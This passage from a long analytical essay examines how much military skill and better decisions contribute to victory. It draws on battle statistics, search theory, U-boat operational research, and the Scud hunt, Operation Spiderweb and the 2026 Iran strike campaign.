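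Suppose that wealth wins battles only because rich armies train more. A study that omits training will attribute the whole effect to wealth. One that measures training badly will split the effect between the two, and one that measures it perfectly will find no separate effect of wealth. Schooling is a crude measure of military skill, so wealth could predict outcomes better than schooling in Beckley's regression even if skill mattered most.

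In their 2012 article *What Determines Military Victory?*, Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz came closest to testing force employment itself. They recorded whether armies had used the modern system in the decisive battles of wars since 1917, and compared this with who won. Armies that used it won more often, as Biddle would expect, but the modern system predicted victory no better than older explanations did. Wealth or regime type may also affect victory through the modern system, if rich or well-governed states are the ones that can train their soldiers to use it.

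These findings weaken the claim that force employment predicts outcomes better than competing factors do, but it could still be the direct cause of victory. If most rich states use the modern system and most poor ones don't, income and tactics will predict nearly the same winners. Poor states that fight well and rich states that fight badly help separate the two causes. North Vietnam, which Beckley treats as an exception, is a familiar example of a poor state that fought well. But there are too few such cases for a regression to separate the causes with much confidence.

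Air power is similarly hard to attribute to a single explanation. *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) covers the decisive battles of conventional wars between 1932 and 2003 and finds that control of the air significantly raised a side's chance of winning both the battle and the war. Control of the air predicted victory in the war better than other well-known factors did. Dupuy classed it as essentially technological, though he allowed that better pilots had occasionally won it with equal or inferior aircraft. Winning it also takes a great deal of money. The finding is good evidence that air superiority matters, but it doesn't show much about what produces that superiority.

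### Battles and wars

Studies of whole wars tend to attribute victory to material strength. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (Henderson and Bayer, 2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capabilities as explanations of victory in wars between states. All three contributed, but relative military capability was the strongest and most consistent predictor. The advantage of democracies depended on whether one country, Israel, was classed as a Western or a non-Western democracy.

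This doesn't contradict the studies in which numbers failed to predict casualties, because the stronger side has time during a war to replace its losses. Kathryn Cochran and Stephen Long estimate that the Americans lost fewer than 0.03 soldiers for each enemy loss in the 1991 Gulf War, while the Soviets lost more than five for each enemy loss in beating Finland in 1939–40. A study that looks only at who won counts both armies as winners and so overrates the Soviets, which is the mistake Millett and colleagues warned against.

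Cochran and Long built a new database to measure efficiency over a longer period. Standard sources list each country's total losses in a war, but when several countries fight on each side, nobody can tell from those totals who inflicted which casualties. They therefore collected casualty figures for individual battles in such wars between 1816 and 1990 from two reference works and more than 70 university-press books, and averaged the figures where sources disagreed. Their database has 615 more battles than the version of CDB90 that Biddle and Long corrected.

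They then combined the battles into a loss-exchange ratio for each country in each war and reran the main statistical models of democratic victory. Democracy had no detectable effect on the ratio. In this larger collection of wars, countries with more material capabilities had more favourable ratios, contrary to Biddle and Long's result for battles, but capabilities here include industry and population as well as troops. Countries with better troops also had more favourable ratios, but researchers in this field often measure troop quality by military spending per soldier, which buys equipment as well as training. The models accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratio.

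Cochran and Long also criticise Grauer and Horowitz for looking only at decisive battles, which historians pick out once they know how the war ended. An army that won ten engagements and then lost the war would appear in such a sample for its defeat rather than its wins. That would understate the effect of skill whenever skilled armies lost long wars to bigger armies. But a researcher who knows that an army collapsed may look harder for its tactical mistakes, which would overstate the effect. Recording only who won also leaves out the winner's losses. China won the Lam Son campaign against Vietnam but decided not to go on to Hanoi because of its losses.

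### Errors in the battle data

CDB90 has a bad record for accuracy. Biddle and Long describe three checks:

| Reviewers | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Army historians, 1984 | 159 entries from eight battles | 67% wrong and another 18% questionable |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, 1997 | 419 entries for twentieth-century battles | 48 involved double counting |
| Biddle and Long | 33 individual figures | Six differed from official histories by at least 20% |

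The Army revised the database in 1986 and 1987. Biddle and Long removed the double counts and corrected the errors they found. They argue that the remaining mistakes are probably random, and so would make real effects harder to detect but wouldn't create false ones.

Random errors in the casualty figures mainly add noise, but random errors in measuring a possible cause make its effect look smaller. If half the variation in recorded schooling were error, a simple regression would find only about half of schooling's true effect. When causes are correlated, a regression also attributes some of the effect of the badly measured ones to the well-measured ones. Economists have reasonable figures for income, while nobody has a good figure for how well a battalion uses cover, so the studies probably underestimate the effect of skill and overestimate that of wealth.

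The database's selection of battles is also skewed, which correcting its figures doesn't fix. The 381 battles come from only 18 of the century's 46 wars between states, and 85 percent of the battles involve the United States, Germany or Israel. All three had unusually capable armies for much of the period, so a factor they happened to share, such as high income or good schools, can look like a general cause of success. Studies that reuse the database use the same selection of battles, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if each had collected its own.

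### Armies choose their battles

Commanders' reluctance to fight at bad odds, which complicated the tests of the three-to-one rule, also distorts regressions. Suppose an army's strength is its numbers multiplied by its quality, and each side knows roughly how strong both armies are. An army outnumbered two to one will accept battle only if its soldiers are about twice as good, or if it has no choice. If armies fought only by choice, the two sides would be about evenly matched in every battle. The larger army would win about half the time, and so would the more skilful one, even though doubling the loser's numbers or quality would have reversed any of the results.

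A researcher who recorded only numbers or only skill in these battles would conclude that the recorded factor doesn't matter, and the one who recorded only numbers might then credit skill with everything. Beckley reasons similarly against the claim that material strength predicts who wins wars no better than a coin toss. Wars tend to break out between opponents who are closely matched in some combination of capability and resolve, so the wars that happen are a poor guide to what would follow if a government attacked an opponent chosen at random.

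Selection can also make skill look more important than it is. If democracies mostly start wars against weak opponents, they will win often and with few losses even if their soldiers are ordinary. Measuring both skill and numbers helps only if some commanders misjudged their chances or had to fight regardless of them. Those battles provide most of the useful variation, but no database identifies them.

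### How large skill's share might be

Dupuy's scores give the most concrete estimates of how much fighting quality matters. A CEV of 1.2 between two competent armies is equivalent to having 20 percent more troops, far less than the Allies' numerical advantage in 1944. A CEV of 2.4, as at Kursk, is equivalent to having 140 percent more. On these figures, differences in fighting quality seem large enough to decide a battle between moderately unequal forces, but too small to make numbers unimportant.

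We can't calculate from these studies what percentage of victory is due to skill. Dupuy's formula multiplies numbers by quality, so the share a statistician assigns to each depends on how much each varied in the sample. Among equally trained armies, skill would account for none of the differences in results, even if all of those armies would have lost without it. Biddle and Long's 42 percent isn't an estimate of skill's share either, since most of it comes from variables that identify particular pairs of countries. Some of the unexplained 58 percent may also be due to skill, such as a general's good decision in a single battle.

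The regressions infer skill from schooling, income and coups, which describe whole societies over many years and affect mechanics, gunners and sergeants as much as generals. None of them compares an army with the same army under a better staff, so they don't show how much skilled command adds by itself. Dupuy's calculation for Antietam comes closest, but it covers only one battle.

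## How far better decisions can stretch sensors and weapons

An analyst calculating the result of a search or a missile strike can keep the equipment fixed and change only the decisions, which nobody can do with recorded battles. The mathematics of searching dates from the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and his colleagues worked for the US Navy on finding German submarines. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) lists later uses, including the hunt for a hydrogen bomb lost in the Mediterranean in 1966 and the US Coast Guard's planning of rescues at sea.

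### What a random search finds

A lookout in an aircraft misses some submarines nearby and spots others far away. Search theorists replace this lookout with an imaginary one who sees everything within a strip of a certain width and nothing outside it. They choose the width so that both lookouts make the same number of sightings, and call it the sweep width. Multiplying it by the aircraft's speed and its hours in the air gives the area swept. Dividing that by the area in which the target may be gives the search coverage, C:

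C = (sweep width × speed × hours) ÷ area

An aircraft with a sweep width of 10 miles and a speed of 150 miles an hour sweeps 1,500 square miles an hour. British aircraft hunted U-boats (German submarines) over about 130,000 square miles of the Bay of Biscay, so one such aircraft would need about 87 hours to reach a coverage of 1.

Those 87 hours would not find every submarine, because the aircraft would search some water twice and some not at all. McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, borrows a comparison with confetti. If you cut up a sheet of paper as big as the floor and throw the pieces in the air, many land on top of each other and part of the floor stays bare. With n pieces, each has a chance of C/n of landing on the target, so the chance that they all miss is (1 − C/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller and more numerous, this approaches e^(−C). The chance of finding the target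 is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−C)

| Coverage | Found by random search | Found if no two tracks overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 100% |

Each extra aircraft finds less than the one before because more of the area it searches has already been searched. Finding 95 percent rather than 63 percent takes three times as many aircraft.

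Better coordination could in principle save most of that extra effort. It makes hardly any difference at a coverage of 0.1, where few tracks overlap anyway, but at a coverage of 1 it would find the remaining 37 percent. The results in the last column are very hard to achieve, however, because real sensors miss targets well within range, crews drift off course, and a moving target can move into water that an aircraft has already searched. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considers the random formula fairly realistic for many, but not all, military uses.

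### What knowledge of the target adds

Suppose there is enough effort for a coverage of 1, and intelligence reports give a 90 percent chance that the target is in the northern half of the area. A planner who ignores the reports and searches evenly has a 63 percent chance of finding it. One who sends everything north doubles the coverage there, and has a chance of

0.9 × (1 − e^(−2)) = 78%

An even search would need a coverage of 1.5 to do as well, so using the reports helps as much as having 50 percent more sensors. No other division of the effort does better, so even a perfect planner cannot exceed 78 percent with random search and the same sensors and reports.

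*The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) addresses the general problem of how to distribute limited effort. In the example, the best plan is to search only the north until the target, if still unfound, is equally likely to be in the north or the south. This happens when total coverage reaches 1.1, after which the planner should divide any further effort equally. The two-stage plan leaves 40 percent fewer misses than an even search, however many sensors are added. This is the same benefit as adding 0.51 to the even search's coverage. For a force with a coverage of 1, that is like having 50 percent more sensors. For a force with a coverage of 3, it is like having only 17 percent more, and the chance of success rises from 95 to 97 percent.

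If the target is equally likely to be anywhere, an even search is the best plan. Sending everything north would lower the chance of finding it from 63 to 43 percent. Trusting worthless reports can lower the chance in the same way, so a planner also has to judge how reliable the information is.

Richardson works through a more realistic case, in which the target is most likely to be near a known point and the probability falls off in every direction along a bell curve. The best search starts at the centre and spreads outward, returning again and again to the middle. The average time to find the target is

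6πσ² ÷ R

where R is the area the sensors sweep per hour and σ measures how uncertain the location is. Halving σ is worth as much as having four times as many sensors. An analyst can sometimes reduce the uncertainty by rereading reports that everybody already has. If the reports don't contain the information, though, somebody has to collect more, which usually takes sensors, spies or codebreakers.

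Most of these results are for stationary targets. Richardson notes that analysts could not solve most problems with moving targets until about 1980, and that multiple targets, false targets and conflicting opinions about a target's location were still difficult to handle in 1986.

### Shooting again after looking

Weapons can duplicate effort in a similar way. Suppose an attacker faces 100 targets and has 150 shots, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If the attacker has to assign every shot in advance, the best plan is to fire two shots at each of 50 targets and one at each of the others. On average, two targets in the first group and ten in the second survive, 12 in all. Most of the second shots are fired at targets that the first shot has already destroyed.

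If the attacker can fire 100 shots, see which 20 targets are still there, and aim the remaining 50 at those, about 0.5 survive on average. To do as well without looking, the attacker would need around 350 shots. This is a much larger gain than the one from searching the right half of the area, but it depends on some demanding conditions:

| How the attacker uses 150 shots | Targets surviving, of 100 |
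|---|---|
| All assigned in advance | 12 |
| 100 fired, perfect check, then 50 at the survivors | 0.5 |
| The same, but the check wrongly reports a tenth of the survivors as destroyed | 2.3 |
| The same, but half the survivors escape before the second round | 10 |

The attacker needs sensors that can tell a destroyed target from an intact one, and enough time to fire again before the survivors move or shoot back. Once the attacker has an accurate list of the survivors, choosing targets is easy. So the gain comes mostly from the sensors and the time, and a staff of ordinary competence would get nearly all of it.

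Looking adds nothing if there are only 100 shots. The attacker would fire one at each target anyway, so no shot would hit a target that was already destroyed, and an average of 20 targets would survive with or without looking. A shot with an 80 percent chance of success destroys at most 0.8 of a target on average, however good the attacker's decisions are, so destroying all 100 takes an average of at least 125 shots.

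### Depth charges and convoys

The best historical evidence on what better decisions add comes from operational research (operations research in America), in which scientists studied how forces were using their existing equipment. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) starts with a field kitchen where soldiers queued to clean their mess kits at two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. Washing took three times as long as rinsing. An analyst suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, which let 50 percent more soldiers through in the same time, and on most days the queue disappeared. This arrangement used all four tubs fully, so any further increase would have required a fifth.

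The British depth charges that aircraft dropped on U-boats had a similarly simple fault. They went off at about 100 feet, too deep to destroy a boat on the surface. According to Lancaster University's account of the work, making the charges big enough to fix this was impractical. Analysts instead suggested a shallower setting, because the boats that aircrews could aim at were on the surface or had just dived. By the time a U-boat reached 100 feet, the aircrew no longer knew where it was and had little chance of hitting it.

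Morse and Kimball report that changing the setting doubled the results, and that the same improvement from better equipment would have taken years and millions of dollars. HistoryNet reports that the American change from 75 feet to 25 increased lethality fivefold. Morse helped run the American work, so his lower figure is the safer one. Explosives and aiming methods were also improving, so the effect of the setting is hard to isolate.

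Merging convoys was another way to get better results without buying more equipment. In attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942, groups of U-boats sank about the same number of merchant ships whether the convoy was large or small. Merchant losses rose with the number of U-boats and were roughly inversely proportional to the number of escorts, while U-boat losses rose with the number of escorts. Suppose the Allies merged two convoys, each with 30 merchant ships and three escorts. By Morse and Kimball's figures, an attack on the combined convoy would sink half as many merchant ships and twice as many U-boats as an attack on either original convoy, which makes the loss-exchange ratio four times as good.

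The Allies did increase the size of convoys, and the results were even better than the analysts had predicted. Morse and Kimball think attacks became so dangerous for U-boats that they went elsewhere. But the Allies were also getting more escorts, new radar and aircraft that could reach the middle of the ocean. The historian Buckley gives the main credit for victory in the Atlantic to these aircraft, which closed the gap in air cover in 1943. The case for larger convoys was sound, but we can't tell how much of the improvement they caused.

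The scientists found many of these problems themselves. A book review published by the Naval Submarine League quotes Patrick Blackett, a physicist who led much of the British work, as saying that commanders had not asked about most of the vital problems. Commanders could also refuse the advice. Air Marshal John Slessor opposed a proposal by the scientists to move bombers to the Bay of Biscay and thought the scientists should stick to their own trade.

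### Where to send the aircraft

Morse and Kimball's clearest example of poor allocation comes from a coastal region where patrol aircraft found only a third as many U-boats as in neighbouring regions, after allowing for the amount of flying and the number of U-boats. The crews flew three-quarters of their hours close to shore and less than 1 percent in the outermost zone, where an hour in the air produced ten times as many sightings. The planners had not noticed the problem because most sightings were near the shore, where most of the aircraft were. Going by the raw numbers, they might even have moved more patrols inshore.

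Morse and Kimball calculated that moving 2,000 flying hours a month to the outer zone would double the region's sightings if the U-boats didn't react. But U-boat crews in the outer zone became more careful once the aircraft arrived, and the advantage over inshore flying fell from tenfold to threefold. The move was still worthwhile, though the benefit was smaller than a calculation based on the crews' earlier behavior would have predicted.

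Commanders also had to choose between missions. Morse and Kimball estimated how many merchant ships each one saved in the second half of 1942:

| Mission | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys known to be under threat | 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4–5 |
| Escorting all convoys | 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | 1 |

Moving a bomber from bombing the bases to patrolling the Bay made it at least four times as useful. McCue repeats the calculation with other wartime figures and gets about the same ratio, with ten ships for Bay patrols and two for bombing. The first and third rows show the value of information. The aircraft and crews were the same, but only about one convoy in ten was under threat, so knowing which convoys were threatened made an escort flight ten times as valuable.

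### The contest in the Bay of Biscay

U-boats from the French ports had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic, and had to surface on the way to recharge their batteries. In ideal conditions a patrol aircraft should have swept about 3,000 square miles an hour, but the actual figure was about 300 at best. Morse and Kimball attribute a factor of about five in this tenfold shortfall to the U-boats staying submerged by day, and suggest that causes such as tired lookouts explain the remaining factor of two. Lookouts could improve with practice, but they could not see a submerged boat however the patrols were arranged.

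In mid-1942 the British began hunting U-boats at night with radar and searchlights. The Germans fitted the U-boats with a receiver that detected the radar in time for them to dive, and the sweep rate fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Early in 1943 the British switched to a shorter wavelength that the receiver couldn't detect, and by midsummer the rate had recovered. It then collapsed again when the U-boats stayed submerged for longer and got better receivers.

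McCue finds that the most effective German countermeasure was an order to stay under water as much as possible, which required no new equipment. A crossing then took about 125 hours instead of 42, but the boat spent only 13 hours on the surface instead of 21. This made the U-boats safer but left them less time to sink ships. McCue also estimates that the average benefit of an innovation by either side disappeared within two months, but the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only two years of monthly figures and a handful of innovations.

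The British had to decide how to divide their flying between day and night. Analysts concluded that the division should make an hour on the surface equally dangerous for a U-boat at any time. If an aircraft sweeps a strip twice as wide by day as at night, and the nights are as long as the days, two-thirds of the flying should be at night. With any other division, the U-boats could surface during the safer half. Against a target that doesn't react, the searcher should instead concentrate on the most likely place. The British couldn't follow the analysts' rule at first, because in the summer of 1942 only a few of their aircraft had the equipment to search at night.

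McCue's monthly figures show roughly where the growth in sinkings came from:

| | 1942 | 1943 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours flown | 28,800 | 70,280 | × 2.4 |
| Sightings per 1,000 hours | 7.3 | 6.2 | × 0.85 |
| Submarines sunk per 100 sightings | 1.9 | 8.5 | × 4.5 |
| Submarines sunk | 4 | 37 | × 9 |

More flying accounts for a factor of 2.4 in the ninefold increase. Sightings per hour fell slightly, even though the aircraft had new radar and German records show about 55 percent more U-boats in the Bay. The largest change was in how often a sighting led to a kill. Wartime analysts attributed this to three decisions (shallower depth-charge settings, wider spacing between charges and a better aiming rule) and to better explosives. Baxter emphasizes the explosives, since Coastal Command, the RAF's maritime force, had only one U-boat kill before 1942, and a depth charge filled with the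 new explosive Torpex finally gave it an effective weapon. A German mistake probably helped too. In the spring of 1943 U-boats had orders to cross on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with their guns, which weren't powerful enough. Better decisions about how to attack might therefore explain a factor of two or three, but the figures don't allow a more exact division.

Codebreaking also makes it hard to know how much credit the planners deserve. In January 1942, when Britain could read the U-boats' messages, aircraft did about three times as well as they did in February with the same equipment. McCue suspects that somebody was quietly sending the aircraft to the right places.

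Better coordination between the British aircraft would have added little for most of the campaign, because there were too few of them to duplicate much of each other's work. McCue's model gives a sweep rate for January 1943 of 73 square miles an hour with no duplication and 72 if the aircraft searched at random. For May 1943, with more flying and deadlier attacks, the figures are 228 and 168, a large enough difference to make coordination worthwhile.

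### When the gains are large and when they run out

The largest wartime gains came from correcting mistakes that nobody had examined, like the depth setting and the inshore patrols. Morse and Kimball were looking for errors of this size, and when comparing very different tactics, they advise treating two as equally good unless one is about three times better. But a force can correct a mistake only once, so after the charges were set to explode at the right depth, changing the setting again could not have doubled the results. A staff that already searches the likely areas and checks its strikes therefore has much less to gain from better advice than the RAF had in 1941.

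The analysts also needed many attempts to learn from. HistoryNet quotes Morse as saying that there was no such thing as an experienced anti-submarine aircrew, because a crew might see only one U-boat in the whole war. His group had to compare reports from many crews to find out what worked. Patrols went out every day, so the analysts could change a tactic, watch the results for a month and correct it. A staff planning a single surprise attack that must destroy nearly everything at once has exercises and simulations but no earlier attacks to compare.

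An improvement can still be useful after the enemy starts to counter it. McCue argues that a series of temporary advantages can be as useful as a permanent one. The Bay patrols support this, because they reduced the U-boats' time at sea even when they sank none. Faster decisions can also shorten an enemy's advantage. The Germans recovered one of the new short-wave radars from a crashed aircraft almost as soon as it came into use, but took about six months to connect it with their losses. A quicker German staff could have denied the British much of that time.

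Quicker or cleverer decisions stop helping when the information or the equipment sets the limit. A planner who knows nothing about where the target is can't do better than searching evenly. A commander with one shot for each target has none to reallocate, and a second round is useless against a target that has moved out of sight. U-boats came close to staying out of sight in 1944, when they got the snorkel, a tube that let them run their diesel engines while submerged. McCue estimates that the snorkel cut the distance at which radar could find them from five miles to about 100 yards.

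## Three campaigns against missiles and bombers

The RAF's experience against U-boats has three recent parallels on land. In 1991 a US-led coalition hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers. In 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers on their airfields, and in 2026 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's missile forces with help from AI. All the attackers used conventional weapons, although some of the Russian bombers can carry nuclear ones.

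### Iraq, 1991: the Scud hunt

On 18 January 1991 Iraq began firing Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel, and soon afterwards at Saudi Arabia. Iraqi engineers had extended the missiles' range but made them less accurate, and by one estimate half would miss by more than two kilometres. The American commander, General Schwarzkopf, considered them militarily insignificant. But Israel was likely to retaliate, and *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001) explains that Washington feared the coalition's Arab members would then leave. The coalition therefore had to be seen going after the launchers.

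Iraqi crews had fired 203 Scuds in the war against Iran and had cut the time they needed to set up and launch from as much as 90 minutes to less than 30. They hid launchers in gullies, culverts and roadside pens and under highway bridges, and put out realistic decoys, some made in East Germany. American analysts guessed that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers but didn't know where they were, because the Iraqis had dispersed them before the bombing started. The launch sites that coalition aircraft bombed on the first night were decoys. Commanders turned to the mobile launchers only four days into the air campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

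From then on they made a large effort. *Scud War, Round Two*, an earlier article in the Air & Space Forces Magazine series, counts 2,493 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against Scud targets, most of them in the first three weeks. Satellites detected the heat of each launch, and aircraft circled over the likely launch areas to try to catch the launchers before they got away. A launcher that leaves at 30 miles an hour can be anywhere within five miles after ten minutes, an area of about 78 square miles. After 50 minutes the area is 25 times as large. Terrain and roads would rule out much of it, but the launcher crews had picked their hiding places beforehand, and aircraft that arrived a few minutes after a launch were still too late.

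Pilots sighted mobile launchers 42 times but could aim well enough to drop a weapon only eight times. A launcher looked almost exactly like a truck on radar and infrared sensors. So the patrols destroyed at most eight real launchers in a war in which Iraq fired 88 missiles.

British and American commandos also searched western Iraq, an area of roughly 29,000 square miles. When they found a target, aircraft took at least 50 minutes to attack it. The British teams at first had no agreed procedure for calling in air strikes and had to use the emergency radio frequency.

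After the war, American special-forces officers claimed up to a dozen launcher kills, and aircrews had reported striking about 100 launchers. According to a later US Department of Defense paper on the missiles, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the Pentagon's post-war study, concluded that most and possibly all of those 100 were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds to a sensor. The Survey said aircraft might have destroyed a few real launchers, but it found no indisputable proof that they had. UN inspectors later found 19 launchers by one account and ten by another. We can't work out the number destroyed by subtracting those from Iraq's starting total. A total of 36 would leave 17 or 26 missing, but the Pentagon thought 36 was probably too low, and Iraq may have hidden some launchers from the inspectors.

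Defenders of the hunt point to the number of launches instead. The US Department of Defense (1996) credits the hunt with cutting launches from an average of five a day in the first ten days to one a day afterwards. Rosenau gives 33 launches in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. The inspectors found 62 complete missiles, so launches didn't fall because Iraq had run out, and the hunt probably did slow the crews down. But launches rose again in the last week of the war, which suggests that the Iraqis were adapting. After the first week, Iraq also fired at the Arab states about as often as at Israel, even though the commandos searched only the area from which it fired at Israel. This is good evidence that the commandos made little difference, but it doesn't show what the aircraft achieved, because they patrolled both areas.

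An Iraqi missile commander's memoir, which the CIA has put online in translation, describes crews firing at Tel Aviv and Riyadh in February while coalition helicopters searched the desert. But the hunt also had a political purpose, which was to keep Israel out of the war. Israel did stay out, apparently in part because the coalition had committed its best troops and aircraft to the search.

Better decisions would have helped somewhat. The coalition could have gone after the mobile launchers from the first day and linked the commandos to the pilots before sending them in. An American intelligence assessment also blamed the way satellite warnings reached the strike aircraft. But better planning would not have enabled the sensors to distinguish launchers from trucks. The coalition had complete control of the air and was skilled enough to destroy Republican Guard brigades almost without loss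 a few weeks later, yet it can't prove that its aircraft destroyed a single mobile launcher. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) draws the general lesson from Iraq and Kosovo that hiding works, particularly for long-range mobile missiles and small units.

The skill of Iraq's missile crews also mattered. Iraq's army prepared its tank positions poorly at 73 Easting, where it piled sand around the tanks, but its missile crews were expert at hiding, firing and leaving because they had practised in a real war.

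### Russia, 2025: Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine had far fewer resources than the coalition of 1991. On 1 June 2025 its security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases, including Belaya in Siberia, with small drones launched by remote control from cargo trucks inside Russia. Pilots steered them through a camera in each drone's nose. According to Ukrinform's *Operation Spiderweb*, the SBU spent 18 months preparing.

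Fried puts the price of most drones used in Ukraine at $350 to $5,800. A hundred drones at the top of that range would cost $580,000, while National Security Journal values a single Tu-22M3 bomber at about $100 million. The trucks, agents and 18 months of work added to the cost, but the exchange still heavily favoured Ukraine.

The SBU said it had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, or 34 percent of Russia's carriers of strategic cruise missiles. Moscow admitted only to fires at bases in two regions. Independent counts fall in between. Janes, a defence-intelligence company, compared videos of the attack with satellite images from before and after it, and counted 12 aircraft destroyed (seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3s and one An-12 transport), two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* also gives about a dozen destroyed,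 and cites American officials' figure of around ten. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counts 15 destroyed on satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage, the highest of these counts and a little over half of Ukraine's claim.

According to Trench Art's *Russia Had 120 Bombers, Then Drones Struck*, Russia had 15 Tu-160s, 47 Tu-95s and 56 Tu-22Ms before the raid, 118 in all. Ukraine's 34 percent seems to come from dividing 41 by about 120. By Janes's count, the raid destroyed 11 of the 118 bombers, or 9 percent, including 15 percent of the Tu-95s, which can reach other continents.

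Ukraine could inflict these large losses in one morning because it didn't have to search for its targets. An air base has runways two miles long that anybody can find on a satellite image, and the bombers stood there for hours or days between flights. The planners could therefore spend 18 months on the plan without it going out of date, whereas an Iraqi launcher's position was useless to the coalition within minutes. A parked bomber is also thin-skinned and often full of fuel, so a very small warhead can destroy it.

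The one remaining hard problem was getting the weapons to the target. Long-range drones and missiles would have had to cross hundreds or thousands of miles of defended airspace, so Ukraine launched the attack from inside the defences. Clever planning can solve this sort of problem, and Ukraine's solution used a weapon it was already making by the thousand. Its success depended on both good planning and poor Russian protection of the bases. Ben Hodges, a retired American general, called the operation daring and well planned, and the Russian protection atrocious.

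Militarnyi's *Satellite Images Confirm Four More Tu-22M3 Bombers Destroyed* reports that three of the Tu-22M3s hit at Belaya were in hardened shelters, so leaving bombers in the open may not fully explain the losses. If the report is right, Russia can't solve the problem just by building shelters like those. It can still make another such raid harder by searching trucks, putting guns and jammers around the airfields, and moving the aircraft more often.

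The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that Spiderweb showed how vulnerable Russia's strategic nuclear forces are. That is true of bombers on the ground, but the raid did not damage the missiles in silos, on mobile launchers or in submarines, and about nine out of ten bombers survived it. Carnegie also thinks the raid showed that Russia won't respond to such attacks with nuclear weapons in a local conventional war, because its doctrine is aimed at deterring the United States. A single raid is weak evidence for that, especially since it left most of Russia's nuclear forces intact.

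### Iran, 2026: Maven's wartime record

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran using some of the world's best aircraft, sensors and weapons, and AI to help choose targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

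The main AI system was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, picks out possible targets and ranks them for human officers to approve. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, added what the institute calls a reasoning layer, and a separate system called Lattice combined sensor data. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. In March, during the war, the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme.

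American commanders mostly praise the system's speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The head of Air Force special operations said intelligence about threats now reached a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. The improvement is relevant because delays like these helped Scud crews escape in 1991. But both officers were describing their own side's tools, and neither said how many launchers the campaign would have destroyed without them.

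Speed doesn't correct bad information. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the press has blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though the Pentagon hasn't published its findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that an AI that copies existing procedures will make such errors faster. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Checking matters more in strikes on launchers too.

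### How many launchers Iran lost

Early estimates suggested that the attackers had solved the problem of mobile missiles. The American think tank JINSA (2026) calculated in early March that Iran had started with 400 launchers, had already lost 75 percent of them and would have only 70 left by 7 March. A week later, The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported less dramatic Israeli and Western figures. In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that American and Israeli analysts disagreed by a factor of two (*US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*). *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that classified American assessments from May were even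 worse for the attackers.

| Date (2026) | Who made the estimate | Launchers Iran still had |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 March | JINSA | 25% |
| First week of March | Israeli military | 40% |
| 12 March | Israeli military | About 33% |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25%, leaving out buried launchers |
| Early April | US intelligence | About 50%, possibly including buried launchers |
| Early May | US intelligence | About 70% |

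The two April estimates may describe the same force. If Iran started with JINSA's figure of 400 launchers, the Israelis thought 80 to 100 could still fire, while the Americans thought about 200 still existed. The difference of 100 to 120 could be intact launchers in tunnels whose entrances had collapsed, which Israel counted as gone and the United States apparently didn't. The Israeli count is more useful for preparing for an attack that night, and the American count is more useful for planning for the next year.

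Burial doesn't so easily explain the increase from 50 percent in April to 70 percent in May, which would be 80 more launchers. If the April count already included buried launchers, digging them out couldn't have raised it. Analysts may have missed some launchers in April, written off others that were only damaged, or mistaken decoys for launchers, as pilots did in 1991. Iran may also have repaired some or built new ones. The published reports don't explain the increase, and the May figure isn't necessarily exact just because it came later. But it makes Israel's March claim that 60 percent were destroyed look much too high, unless "destroyed" included every launcher temporarily out of reach.

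The campaign slowed down, by Israel's own estimates. Israel estimated that 60 percent of the launchers were gone after about a week. If the attackers had kept finding launchers at the same rate, they would have destroyed 60 percent of the remainder in the second week, bringing the total to 84 percent. Israel's estimate rose only to about 67 percent. These numbers are rough, but a slowdown this sharp suggests that the surviving launchers were harder to find than the ones already lost. Ankit Panda, a missile expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thought Iran was probably adapting and might be saving its launchers by using them less and firing more drones.

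The Pentagon preferred to count launches. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 19 March that missile attacks on American forces were down 90 percent. The drop mattered to the people under attack, but it doesn't show how many launchers were left. Iraq's launches fell by about two-thirds in 1991, even though the coalition had destroyed few launchers and possibly none.

### Tunnels, scarce weapons and the end of the target list

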